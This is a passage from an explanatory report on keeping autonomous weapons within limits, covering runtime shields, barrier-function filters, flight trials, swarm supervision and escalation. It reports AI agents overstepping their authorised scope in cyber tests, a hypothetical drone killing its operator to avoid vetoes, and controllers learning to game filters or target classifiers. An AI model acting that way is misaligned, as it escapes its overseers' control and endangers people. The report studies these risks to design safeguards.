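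No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues partly blame the rarity of breaches and the noise in small samples, and they recommend adding safeguards when the controller is in use. When they allowed the older methods some breaches, the controllers became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward.

### Checking every command

A runtime filter sits between the controller and the aircraft. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the filter can either switch to a simple backup controller or change the command just enough to keep the aircraft within its limits. In both cases, engineers can analyse the filter without understanding the neural network.

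One kind of filter, called a shield, starts from a rule such as "always stay inside the area, and never begin a dive that would end after noon". Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm then uses a simplified model of the aircraft to mark every action that could make a breach unavoidable later. For example, if the aircraft needs three map squares to turn around, the shield blocks a move that would leave it facing the boundary from two squares away, even though it would still be inside the area.

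*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the founding paper, showed that a shield can work without information about the controller's internals. In its demonstrations, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The method's main drawback was that someone had to supply an approximate model of which actions were unsafe in which situations.

Researchers have since tried to design shields that need less knowledge. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that existing shields usually assume known probabilities for how the system will move, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their shield accepts a range of probabilities and guards against the worst case in it. For example, if strong gusts occur on between 2% and 6% of approaches, the shield would use whichever rate in that range made a breach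 most likely.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that learns from experience how the system moves. It lets the controller act only while a backup controller could very probably bring the system back to a region already known to be safe. Risk adds up across decisions, so to keep the chance of a breach below 1% over an hour, with one decision a second, each decision must carry a risk of less than three in a million. The safety proof still requires a backup controller, a safe region to return to and known limits on outside disturbances.

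### Slowing down before the line

A control barrier function is a more continuous way to build a filter. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory. Let h be the margin to the limit, for example the distance to the geofence in metres. It is positive inside the fence, zero on the line and negative outside. The filter requires the rate at which h changes to satisfy:

**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

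The constant α determines how quickly the margin may shrink. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the line may approach it at up to 100 metres a second. At 100 metres, the maximum is 10 metres a second, and at the line it is zero. Since the margin can't shrink by more than about a tenth of its current size each second, it can get close to zero but not go below it.

The filter predicts what each of the controller's commands would do to h. If a command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that does. A single filter can handle several limits if h is the smallest of their margins, just as one failed check forbids an attack under the combined rule described earlier.

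But an aeroplane cannot slow to 10 metres a second and stay in the air. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, found that distance alone does not work as a barrier function for a fixed-wing aircraft, because the pilot's commands change the aircraft's speed and direction first and its distance from the fence only afterwards. When they added velocity to the function, the filter still could not roll the aircraft into a turn. In simulation, it slowed the aircraft and would have commanded it to stop in front of the fence. With a third version that also accounted for turning, the simulated aircraft turned away and flew along the fence.

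### A turn that needs 255 metres

The distance an aircraft needs for such a turn follows from its speed and bank angle. If V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle, the radius of a level turn is:

**R = V² / (g × tan φ)**

At 50 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the turn radius R is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence must turn 90 degrees to fly parallel to it, and moves one radius closer during the turn. The filter must therefore start the turn at least 255 metres from the fence, because any later turn at that speed and bank would cross it.

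In practice it needs to act earlier. If the aircraft takes two seconds to roll into the turn, it may need up to 100 metres more. The turn lasts eight seconds, during which a wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the fence carries the aircraft another 80 metres. Speed matters most, because doubling it to 100 metres a second quadruples the turn's radius to about a kilometre.

A simple filter could turn the aircraft back whenever it came within 255 metres of the line, but in a box one kilometre across, only 24% of the area is more than 255 metres from every edge. An aircraft that approaches the line at a shallow angle of 30 degrees needs only about 34 metres to turn parallel to it, so a filter that takes account of heading can let the aircraft use most of the outer strip.

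The filter also has to keep the aircraft out of places that are inside the limits but have no way out. For example, an aircraft cannot turn round in a permitted corridor 400 metres wide with a closed end, because a half-circle at this speed and bank is 510 metres across.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof that the aircraft will stay inside the fence assumes that the filter has the aircraft's correct position, or that engineers have added the largest possible position error to the 255 metres.

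The filter also needs a correct model of how the aircraft moves. Ice on the wings or a damaged control surface can make a turn wider than the model predicts. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied what happens to such filters when the real system departs from the model. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by making the filter act sooner, but this leaves the aircraft less usable area.

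The aircraft must also be able to carry out the filter's commands. If the filter commands a bank of 60 degrees and the aircraft can bank only 30, the turn has a radius of about 441 metres instead of 147. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not account for such limits, and that simply capping its commands would void the formal guarantee. They tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in their simulations. They plan to solve the problem by adding a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can always complete, such as a gentle turn, and having the filter keep that manoeuvre available.

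The filter must also start in time and check often enough. It cannot keep an aircraft from crossing the line if the aircraft is already 100 metres away and flying straight at it when the filter is switched on. If the filter checks ten times a second, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second travels five metres between checks.

### How often simulated controllers broke their limits

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared all three approaches on two simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle had to follow a winding path without leaving its lane. In the second, a small quadrotor drone had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling three metres high. The researchers chose paths that went outside the limits, so following them perfectly would have breached those limits. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting controller on 1,000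 runs.

| Approach | Lane: runs with a breach | Loop: runs with a breach | Typical distance from the path (lane / loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 98.2% | 52.7% | 0.53 m / 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 0% | 0.1% | 1.11 m / 1.14 m |
| Constrained training, Lagrangian | 70.0% | 41.4% | 0.52 m / 1.94 m |
| Constrained training, CPO | 35.8% | 30.0% | 2.51 m / 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 0% | 0% | 1.75 m / 3.71 m |
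| Older shield with a backup controller | 2.2% | 0% | 0.68 m / 1.99 m |
| Yun and colleagues' filter | 0% | 0% | 0.53 m / 0.59 m |

Constrained training did badly. In the worst CPO breach, the vehicle went 77 metres beyond the edge of its lane. The high penalty did surprisingly well, failing in only about ten of 10,000 loops, and the drone never went more than four millimetres above the ceiling. On these numbers alone, an engineer might reasonably prefer a high penalty to the older shield.

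However, the penalty's results apply only to the tasks tested. A mission that offered a larger gain for crossing the line could produce breaches that did not occur in the test. Even with no breaches in 10,000 independent runs, the true breach rate could be up to 0.03%, at 95% confidence. By contrast, the filter of Yun and colleagues has a proof that covers every starting point from which its backup manoeuvre can reach safety, provided the model of motion is correct.

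Yun and colleagues also removed their filter from the drone's controller after training. Every run then broke the limit, because the controller had learned to rely on the filter. When they added the filter only after training, the drone never broke the limit but followed its path 41–45% less accurately. Training with the filter on therefore improves accuracy, but the controller does not learn to stay within the limit by itself if the filter fails in flight. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a design that combines a penalty during training with a filter in operation. For a weapon, a combination like this seems wiser than a filter alone.

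These results come from simulations of fairly simple machines. Molnar and colleagues also tried their filter on a neural network flying a detailed computer model of the X-62, a modified F-16 fighter that trained controllers have flown in real life. The filter prevented a collision with another aircraft, but that test did not include a geofence.

### No safe distance from a mistaken identity

A filter is well suited to enforcing limits on area, time and number of attacks. Time needs slightly different treatment because it runs out at the same rate whatever the controller does. The filter can only refuse to start a dive that would end too late, and break off one that is taking longer than expected. To enforce a cap on attacks, the filter needs only a counter and a lock on the weapon.

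The limit "attack only missile launchers" is harder to enforce. Engineers could define h as the class score minus the threshold, so a score of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.9 would give an h of 0.07. The filter could then block every attack with a negative h and stop the controller from lowering the threshold. But it would guarantee only that the score met the threshold. If the recognition software gave an ambulance a score of 0.97, the filter would allow the attack while working as designed.

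A measured position can also be wrong, but engineers can often establish that it is accurate to within 50 metres and move the fence in by 50 metres. They cannot do the same for the class score, because a margin of 0.07 does not correspond to any particular amount of fog or camouflage, and no law of motion predicts how the score will change when a truck turns a corner. Researchers can prove for some neural networks that slightly altering the pixels will not change the answer, but this does not prove that the answer was right. Yun and colleagues leave limits that depend on perception to future work, and no guarantee comparable to the one for a geofence exists for such limits.

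| Limit | What a filter can enforce | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The aircraft turns before the line, and no dive starts towards a point outside it | The position error is no larger than expected |
| Time | No dive starts too late | The clock is right |
| Number of attacks | The weapon locks when it reaches the cap | The count is right |
| Target class | No attack goes ahead below the threshold score | The object is what the software takes it for |
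| Surroundings | No strike lands near a building on the protected list | The list is complete, and the sensor has not missed anyone nearby |

Reinforcement learning can make the class check less reliable than it was in testing. In the earlier example, the system looked once at each of 400 civilian vehicles, and an error rate of 0.5% gave 2 expected wrong attacks. Suppose the training rewards attacks, and the filter allows an attack as soon as a single look produces a high enough score. The controller could then learn to circle each vehicle until it finds an angle from which the vehicle looks like a launcher. With 20 looks at each vehicle and independent errors, 9.5% of the civilian vehicles, or about 38 instead of 2, would be mistaken for a launcher at least once.

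Engineers can make this harder by requiring most of the looks to agree, or by giving the filter its own sensor and recognition software that played no part in the controller's training. Both precautions are sensible, but neither lets engineers prove that the class limit will hold. Replacing the trained controller with hand-written rules would not help much either, because the weapon would still have to recognise its target, and an ambulance misclassified as a launcher would be in the same danger.

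## How have AI pilots and agents behaved under limits?

Most public evidence on trained controllers in military aircraft comes from air combat trials, first in a simulator and then in real fighters. Armed forces have published very little about how often these controllers broke a limit. AI companies have disclosed more about language-model agents whose limits are set in written instructions.

### AlphaDogfight

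In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) attribute the win to the program's aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks.

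The program would turn straight towards its opponent, fire, and swerve away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. US training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict head-on gun attacks. The rules prevent accidents and keep pilots from flying into the wreckage of an aircraft they have just shot down.

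The simulation left these rules out, so Heron's program was not disobeying them. Both aircraft routinely broke them, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. But Banger said years of training had made him uncomfortable with getting so close, and that the AI exploited this. Human pilots bring habits from earlier training into a new setting, but Heron's program had no reason to keep a distance that nobody had included in its training.

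The simulation set a minimum altitude, and in earlier rounds Heron's programs went below it in almost half of their defensive situations. The company then concentrated on training them to stay above it. In the last fight, Banger dived towards the minimum altitude to exploit the old weakness, but the program did not go below it. Training had reduced the breaches within months, although one fight is a very small test. Banger's tactic suggests that an enemy who knows a weapon's limits can use them, for instance by sheltering just outside its geofence.

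The trials provide little evidence about the decision to fire, because the program had no trigger. The simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose. The program also received perfect information about both aircraft, so it never had to recognise a target.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA's next programme put trained AI controllers into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such fights in real aircraft.

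This time, engineers trained and tested the controllers on staying within the aircraft's flight envelope, avoiding collisions, obeying the training rules, and attacking only within permitted zones and with a clear line of fire, according to a Pentagon statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that the aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Engineers also limited the load on the airframe, which the simulations had not done, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

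TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes how the team supplemented training with "safety trips", software meant to prevent dangerous or unethical actions. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

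The pilots had little time to intervene if something went wrong. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the pilots had about 0.6 seconds before the aircraft broke the 1,000-foot limit and 1.1 seconds before a collision. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. A safety pilot therefore protects much better against a slow error, such as a gradual descent towards the minimum altitude, than against a sudden turn at close range.

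According to The Debrief, Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said there were "no violations of the training rules" during the campaign. He also credited the aircraft's safety features, which makes it hard to tell how well the controllers behaved by themselves. The safety software could have corrected a controller many times without any rule being broken. The public accounts do not give the number of corrections. Shield AI describes "near-zero" violations as a priority but gives no count.

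Even if no flight broke a rule, 21 flights are too few to show that breaches are rare. A controller that broke a rule on 13% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 without a breach. Engineers also reprogrammed the controllers almost daily, so the flights did not all test the same software.

During the flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, which resembles Heron's tactics in 2020. They suggested a rule that tied the closing speed to the distance from the opponent. Engineers added it to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The simulations had apparently not made the problem obvious, which is a good argument for testing in real aircraft.

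The tests also left out much of what a weapon would face in war. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The record therefore mostly covers flying limits and provides almost no evidence on whether a controller would attack only the right target class.

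A later series of flights gives better evidence about those flying limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a runtime filter on the X-62A and had a human pilot try to break the limits it enforced. As the aircraft neared a limit, the filter blended more and more of a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The aircraft never broke its limits on acceleration, altitude or position, including a geofence, in 14 test scenarios over five flights.

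Deliberate attempts to break a limit test it much harder than ordinary flying does. However, the filter was supervising a human pilot. It works the same way whoever sends the commands, but a trained controller might send combinations of commands that no pilot would think to try.

### A Gripen over the Baltic

In May and June 2025, Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter made by the Swedish company Saab over the Baltic Sea. By the third flight, on 3 June, it was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D at long range, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors, which made the test more realistic in this respect than the X-62A flights.

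In tests of Helsing's AI agent Centaur on a Saab Gripen E fighter, the pilot decided whether to fire, and the weapons were simulated. The pilot could also take back control, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. Saab (2025) wrote that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", whereas Helsing (2025) wrote that it gave the pilot "fire commands". Saab's wording describes the pilot's role better, since the pilot could ignore the cue. But a pilot who has let the AI fly the whole engagement may have little basis for disagreeing with it. The companies do not appear to have published a list of Centaur's limits or a count of breaches.

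### Uncrewed aircraft that fire missiles

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time. The missile was inert and the target was digital, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

In DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force promised that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that they could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* suggests how both statements can be true. In that launch,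 software found the target and plotted the interception, a person on the ground ordered the shot, and the software then released the missile.

An operator who approves an attack on a particular aircraft is using the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead allowed attacks on any aircraft north of a certain line for ten minutes, the drone would be acting on pre-delegated authority. The Air Force's promise rules out pre-delegated authority, but the service did not explain in its announcement whether the software would also prevent it.

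In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A drone broad tactical commands, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Another drone, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

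Uncrewed aircraft from two other countries have already destroyed real targets, with Turkey's Kizilelma shooting one down on 28 November 2025 and Australia's MQ-28A destroying a drone on 8 December. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* expects such aircraft to refer decisions to release weapons to human operators, but it does not say who ordered these two shots.

| Trial | Who decided to fire | Public evidence on limits |
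|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Nobody; the simulator scored hits automatically | Frequent altitude breaches in early rounds; training rules left out |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Mock combat only | Officials reported no breaches of the training rules, but gave no count of software corrections |
| Gripen E, 2025 | The pilot, after a cue from the AI | No compliance figures appear to be public |
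| US collaborative combat aircraft, 2026 | A human operator | No compliance figures appear to be public |

Kendall argued in 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose". That may be right for a gunfight decided in fractions of a second, but it is less convincing for missiles fired from far away. Two aircraft 60 kilometres apart, closing at 600 metres a second, have 100 seconds before they meet. Waiting a few seconds for an operator's approval is then much less of a disadvantage, as long as the communications link works.

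### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but whose operator sometimes vetoed an attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator to stop the vetoes, and when it began to lose points for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation.

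The simulation Hamilton described never happened. He said afterwards that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The story is therefore no evidence of how often a trained controller would turn on its operator.

It does illustrate how taking away points for one unwanted act can leave another way to earn the same reward, as with the tower. AlphaDogfight is better evidence that a trained controller may do things its designers would not want in real life, because those programs actually existed.

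The story also depends on the drone treating the operator's silence as permission to attack. If it needed a new approval for each attack, killing the operator would prevent it from earning any more points. Supervised weapons do treat silence as permission, but the older ones, such as Phalanx, follow fixed rules and do not learn to collect points. Engineers who put a trained controller in a supervised weapon would have good reason to keep the operator's veto and the list of permitted targets in separate software that the controller cannot influence.

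### Agents with written limits

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model trained on text to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Users often set its limits in words, for example "test only the computers on this list". Unless separate software also restricts what the agent can do, it stays within those limits only if the model follows the instruction.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during cyber-security tests and reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency, so the people who set them up were at least partly at fault.

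The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour in simulation. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so these figures do not show how often the released product would do the same. The older model may also have tried just as often and failed more, so the difference does not prove that the newer one was less obedient.

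In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious enough to delay the product rather than add more safeguards around the model.

### From a cyber test to a weapon

None of these rates can be applied to a munition. A cyber agent can choose from a huge range of actions, and its task is to find ways past barriers, whereas the controller of a loitering munition can do little except steer, dive or break off. A runtime filter can also enforce the munition's geofence even if the controller doesn't follow instructions.

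The comparison matters more when more of the limits are left to the controller. An order such as "protect the bombers but stay away from the town" requires software to decide how far to stay from the town and what to do when the two aims conflict. If a language model interpreted that order, the force would be relying on the same kind of obedience that failed in the cyber tests. The public does not know what kind of software interpreted the F-22 pilot's commands in October.

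A separate filter would reduce the danger, but perhaps by less than its failure rate implies. If a controller tries to break a limit on one mission in ten, and the filter misses one attempt in 1,000, a breach should occur on about one mission in 10,000. This assumes that the filter's failures are unrelated to what the controller does. Gusts of wind push an aircraft towards the fence at random, but a controller trained to complete its mission may learn to repeat whatever the filter misses. The breach rate could then be much closer to one mission in ten. Engineers can make this less likely by keeping the final filter out of the controller's training, though with the kind of loss in accuracy that Yun and colleagues measured.

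## What happens to the limits when hundreds of weapons act together?

A commander with one munition in the air and a working radio link can ask to see each target before the strike. If 500 munitions each find a possible target every ten minutes, the staff have 50 targets to review each minute. At 30 seconds a target, 25 officers would have to work without a break, and all 500 munitions would need radio links. The commander can instead approve one set of conditions before launch, which takes little longer for 500 munitions than for five.

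People can still approve each attack individually in a large force if targets are rare enough. If each munition finds a target only every five hours, the same force produces fewer than two requests a minute, and a single officer could just about keep up.

### How many vehicles can one person direct?

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one operator can handle. If N is the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, and I is the time the operator needs to instruct it, then:

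**fan-out = (N + I) / I**

One operator can direct 11 robots if each works alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier research found a limit of eight to twelve robots. To direct 174 robots one at a time, at 30 seconds each, an operator would have to leave each alone for almost an hour and a half. The alternative is to give one command to many robots at once.

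Taranta and colleagues, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, took this approach in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms for infantry. In its final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator drew areas to scan, routes and no-go zones on a map, and set timers to start each stage. In one mission, nine commands and 14 drawn markings were enough to send out every available vehicle. The operator set limits on area and time, while software assigned the vehicles and planned their movements.

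The experiment provides little evidence about attacks. The vehicles mostly did reconnaissance, with simulated weapons and targets, and attempts to engage mock enemies often failed because of navigation and sensor errors. The operator also had help from a commander who chose the plan, an engineer who monitored the network and the robots, and a field officer who handled launches, repairs and safety with eight or nine assistants. The whole team had about 14 vehicles per person.

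A second team, led by Raytheon, had one operator control 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied that team's swarm commander, who completed the missions but whose estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. Each overload lasted only a few minutes, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. That may be harmless during a search, but a supervisor who has to stop a wrong attack may have only seconds to do it.

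Sudden changes in the size of a swarm can make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, the volunteers were less accurate than when the number stayed the same. Software could do this task, so the result only hints at what might happen when a second wave of weapons arrives.

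Companies and state media have claimed other ratios of weapons to operators. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports that, according to Russia's state arms company Rostec, one operator controlled ten loitering munitions, confirming the target while software divided up the attack. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* describes a live-fire test in Florida by the software company Auterion, in which one operator designated three targets for three drones. Chinese state television claims that one person can control 96 drones with a system called Atlas, which reportedly identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets by itself. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that nobody has independently verified this.

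| Trial | Vehicles per operator | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman, OFFSET | 174 | Areas, routes, no-go zones and timing |
| Raytheon, OFFSET | 130 real and 30 simulated | Which prepared "play" to run, with small adjustments |
| Atlas (claimed) | Up to 96 | Unclear; software reportedly picked the target |
| Rostec (claimed) | 10 | Whether to attack the target the drones had found |
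| Auterion (claimed) | 3 | Each target |

In these trials, the operators known to have approved targets had ten vehicles or fewer, while those with more than a hundred vehicles set areas or chose plans. Five trials with different equipment cannot establish a rule, but this difference is to be expected, because more vehicles can require more approvals than an operator has time to give.

### One weapon in a thousand

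Suppose each weapon has a 0.1% chance of breaking one of its limits during a mission. A commander might accept that risk for one weapon. If a force launches n weapons that fail independently, and p is the chance of a breach by each, then:

**chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each weapon has a 0.1% chance of breaching its limits, and the weapons fail independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 weapons breaches them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, engineers would have to make each weapon about 100 times less likely to breach its limits.

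The weapons may not fail independently, because they may carry the same software, map and target description, and one spoofing transmitter can mislead every receiver within range. If each of 1,000 weapons has a 0.1% chance of breaking the limit, the average is one breach per mission whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more breaches is about one in nine million. In the extreme case of a shared fault, there is a one in a thousand chance that all 1,000 weapons break the limit together, and otherwise none does. A commander who knows only the failure rate of a single weapon can't tell these cases apart, so testers have to look for shared faults separately.

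Large forces are manageable only if their weapons share common software. Taranta and colleagues could update 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes. At that speed, engineers could correct an error quickly, but they could also spread a new one just as fast. A force with 1,000 weapons could reduce the danger of a shared error by launching 100 first and the rest only after someone has checked what the first 100 hit. This requires a drone or another observer to watch the strikes, and it gives the enemy time to react.

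### A cap on the whole force

A limit of one engagement per weapon allows 500 weapons to make 500 engagements. The commander may expect only 50 because targets are scarce, but if a column of civilian trucks matches the target class, all 500 weapons may attack.

The weapons could keep a shared count over a radio network to cap total attacks at 50. If the network split in half after 20 attacks, each half would still have 30 left on its count, so together they could make 60 more, for a total of 80. Networks do break up in this way. In earlier OFFSET experiments, concrete buildings created large radio dead zones. Taranta and colleagues also relied on a central program to assign tasks, and if it failed, nobody could command the swarm.

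The commander can instead divide the total before launch, for example by allowing 25 attacks in the north and 25 in the south. Staff can enforce this without any communications link by giving 25 weapons in each area permission to attack once and using the rest only to search. If the north turns out to have 40 targets and the south five, the force can attack only 30 of them, although the total of 50 would have allowed all 45.

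Transferable permits combine the two methods. Fifty weapons each start with a permit for one attack, which they can pass to another weapon by radio. The sender has to delete its permit before the receiver can use it, so a lost message destroys the permit rather than duplicating it. Even if the whole network fails, the force can make no more than 50 attacks.

Even a correct cap on the total number of attacks does not control how they combine. Suppose a town has two bridges, and a weapon may attack one only if the other is open, so that ambulances can cross. Two weapons target different bridges at the same moment, and each detects that the other bridge is open and attacks. Each weapon stayed within its limit, but the town lost both bridges. The staff could have prevented this by removing one bridge from the target list before launch.

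Civilian harm also adds up across attacks. If each of 500 attacks has an expected toll of 0.1 civilian deaths, the expected total is 50. A commander who judged one attack acceptable still has to decide whether the whole operation is acceptable.

### When the enemy's weapons reply

Suppose two countries each declare a patrol zone at sea, and the zones overlap by ten kilometres. Country A's rules let its drones patrol the overlap, while country B's rules let its weapons fire at any drone that enters. B shoots down one of A's drones. A's rules then allow a strike on the launcher that fired, and B's rules allow a reply to that strike, so the fighting continues even though neither country has broken its limits.

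Whether an exchange of attacks dies out depends on both sides' rules. Suppose side A launches four attacks for every five it receives, which looks restrained. If side B launches one for each it receives, the exchange shrinks by a fifth with every round, and B makes about five attacks in all for each one it started with. But if B launches three for every two it receives, each round is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as large as the last. After 20 rounds, which take five minutes at 15 seconds each, the rounds are about 38 times their original size. A's commander wrote the same rules in both cases and may not know B's.

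A cap on A's attacks would end A's part in this exchange once A reached it. B could also use cheap decoys to make A reach the cap, then launch its real attack, so A has reason to count shots at incoming missiles separately from strikes on launchers. Another option is for weapons to stop firing after, say, ten attacks in a minute until a person renews their authority to attack. This pause would not suit a ship under missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the bypassing of such human "firebreaks" among the risks of military AI.

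Countries could also agree on how their drones should behave when they meet. Breaking Defense reported that a tabletop game by two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, led to a recommendation that the United States take the lead in writing rules for avoiding collisions with Chinese uncrewed vehicles.

### What the wargames found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Players ran a future conflict between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, with many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Players also changed how autonomous their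 systems were to show resolve. Loosening a weapon's limits could therefore serve as a threat as well as a way to fight faster.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with one destroyer, which bewildered the American players. China then turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets. When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

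This account only partly fits RAND's emphasis on speed. Misunderstanding and a willingness to attack uncrewed machines seem to have mattered at least as much, and the Japanese and American side decided to sink the submarine after judging China's behaviour unacceptable. So the game is weak evidence that two sets of automated rules would escalate while people watched. It was also a single exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently.

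Game designers' assumptions can influence the results too. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) represented autonomous vehicles by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game. If a designer writes rules that make autonomous vehicles react faster, the game can't show whether real ones would.

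Simulations with language models do not depend on a few human players, but they test decisions that a munition's controller does not make. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes one in which all five models tested escalated, in some cases to nuclear weapons. These were off-the-shelf models making military and diplomatic decisions for countries.

Autonomy might also slow escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that fear of losing quickly to faster machines could push a country towards nuclear weapons, but that autonomous systems could also reduce leaders' fear of the worst by giving them nearly live information about enemy forces. The benefit would come mainly from autonomous reconnaissance, which a country can have without letting weapons select targets.

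### Is the software that assigns targets a weapon?

When software distributes targets among hundreds of drones, the drones may make very few decisions themselves. Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should therefore extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons by itself. Officials still tend to apply it only to the drone or munition. If a program picks a tank and sends a drone to hit it, a review of the drone alone leaves out the program that chose the target.

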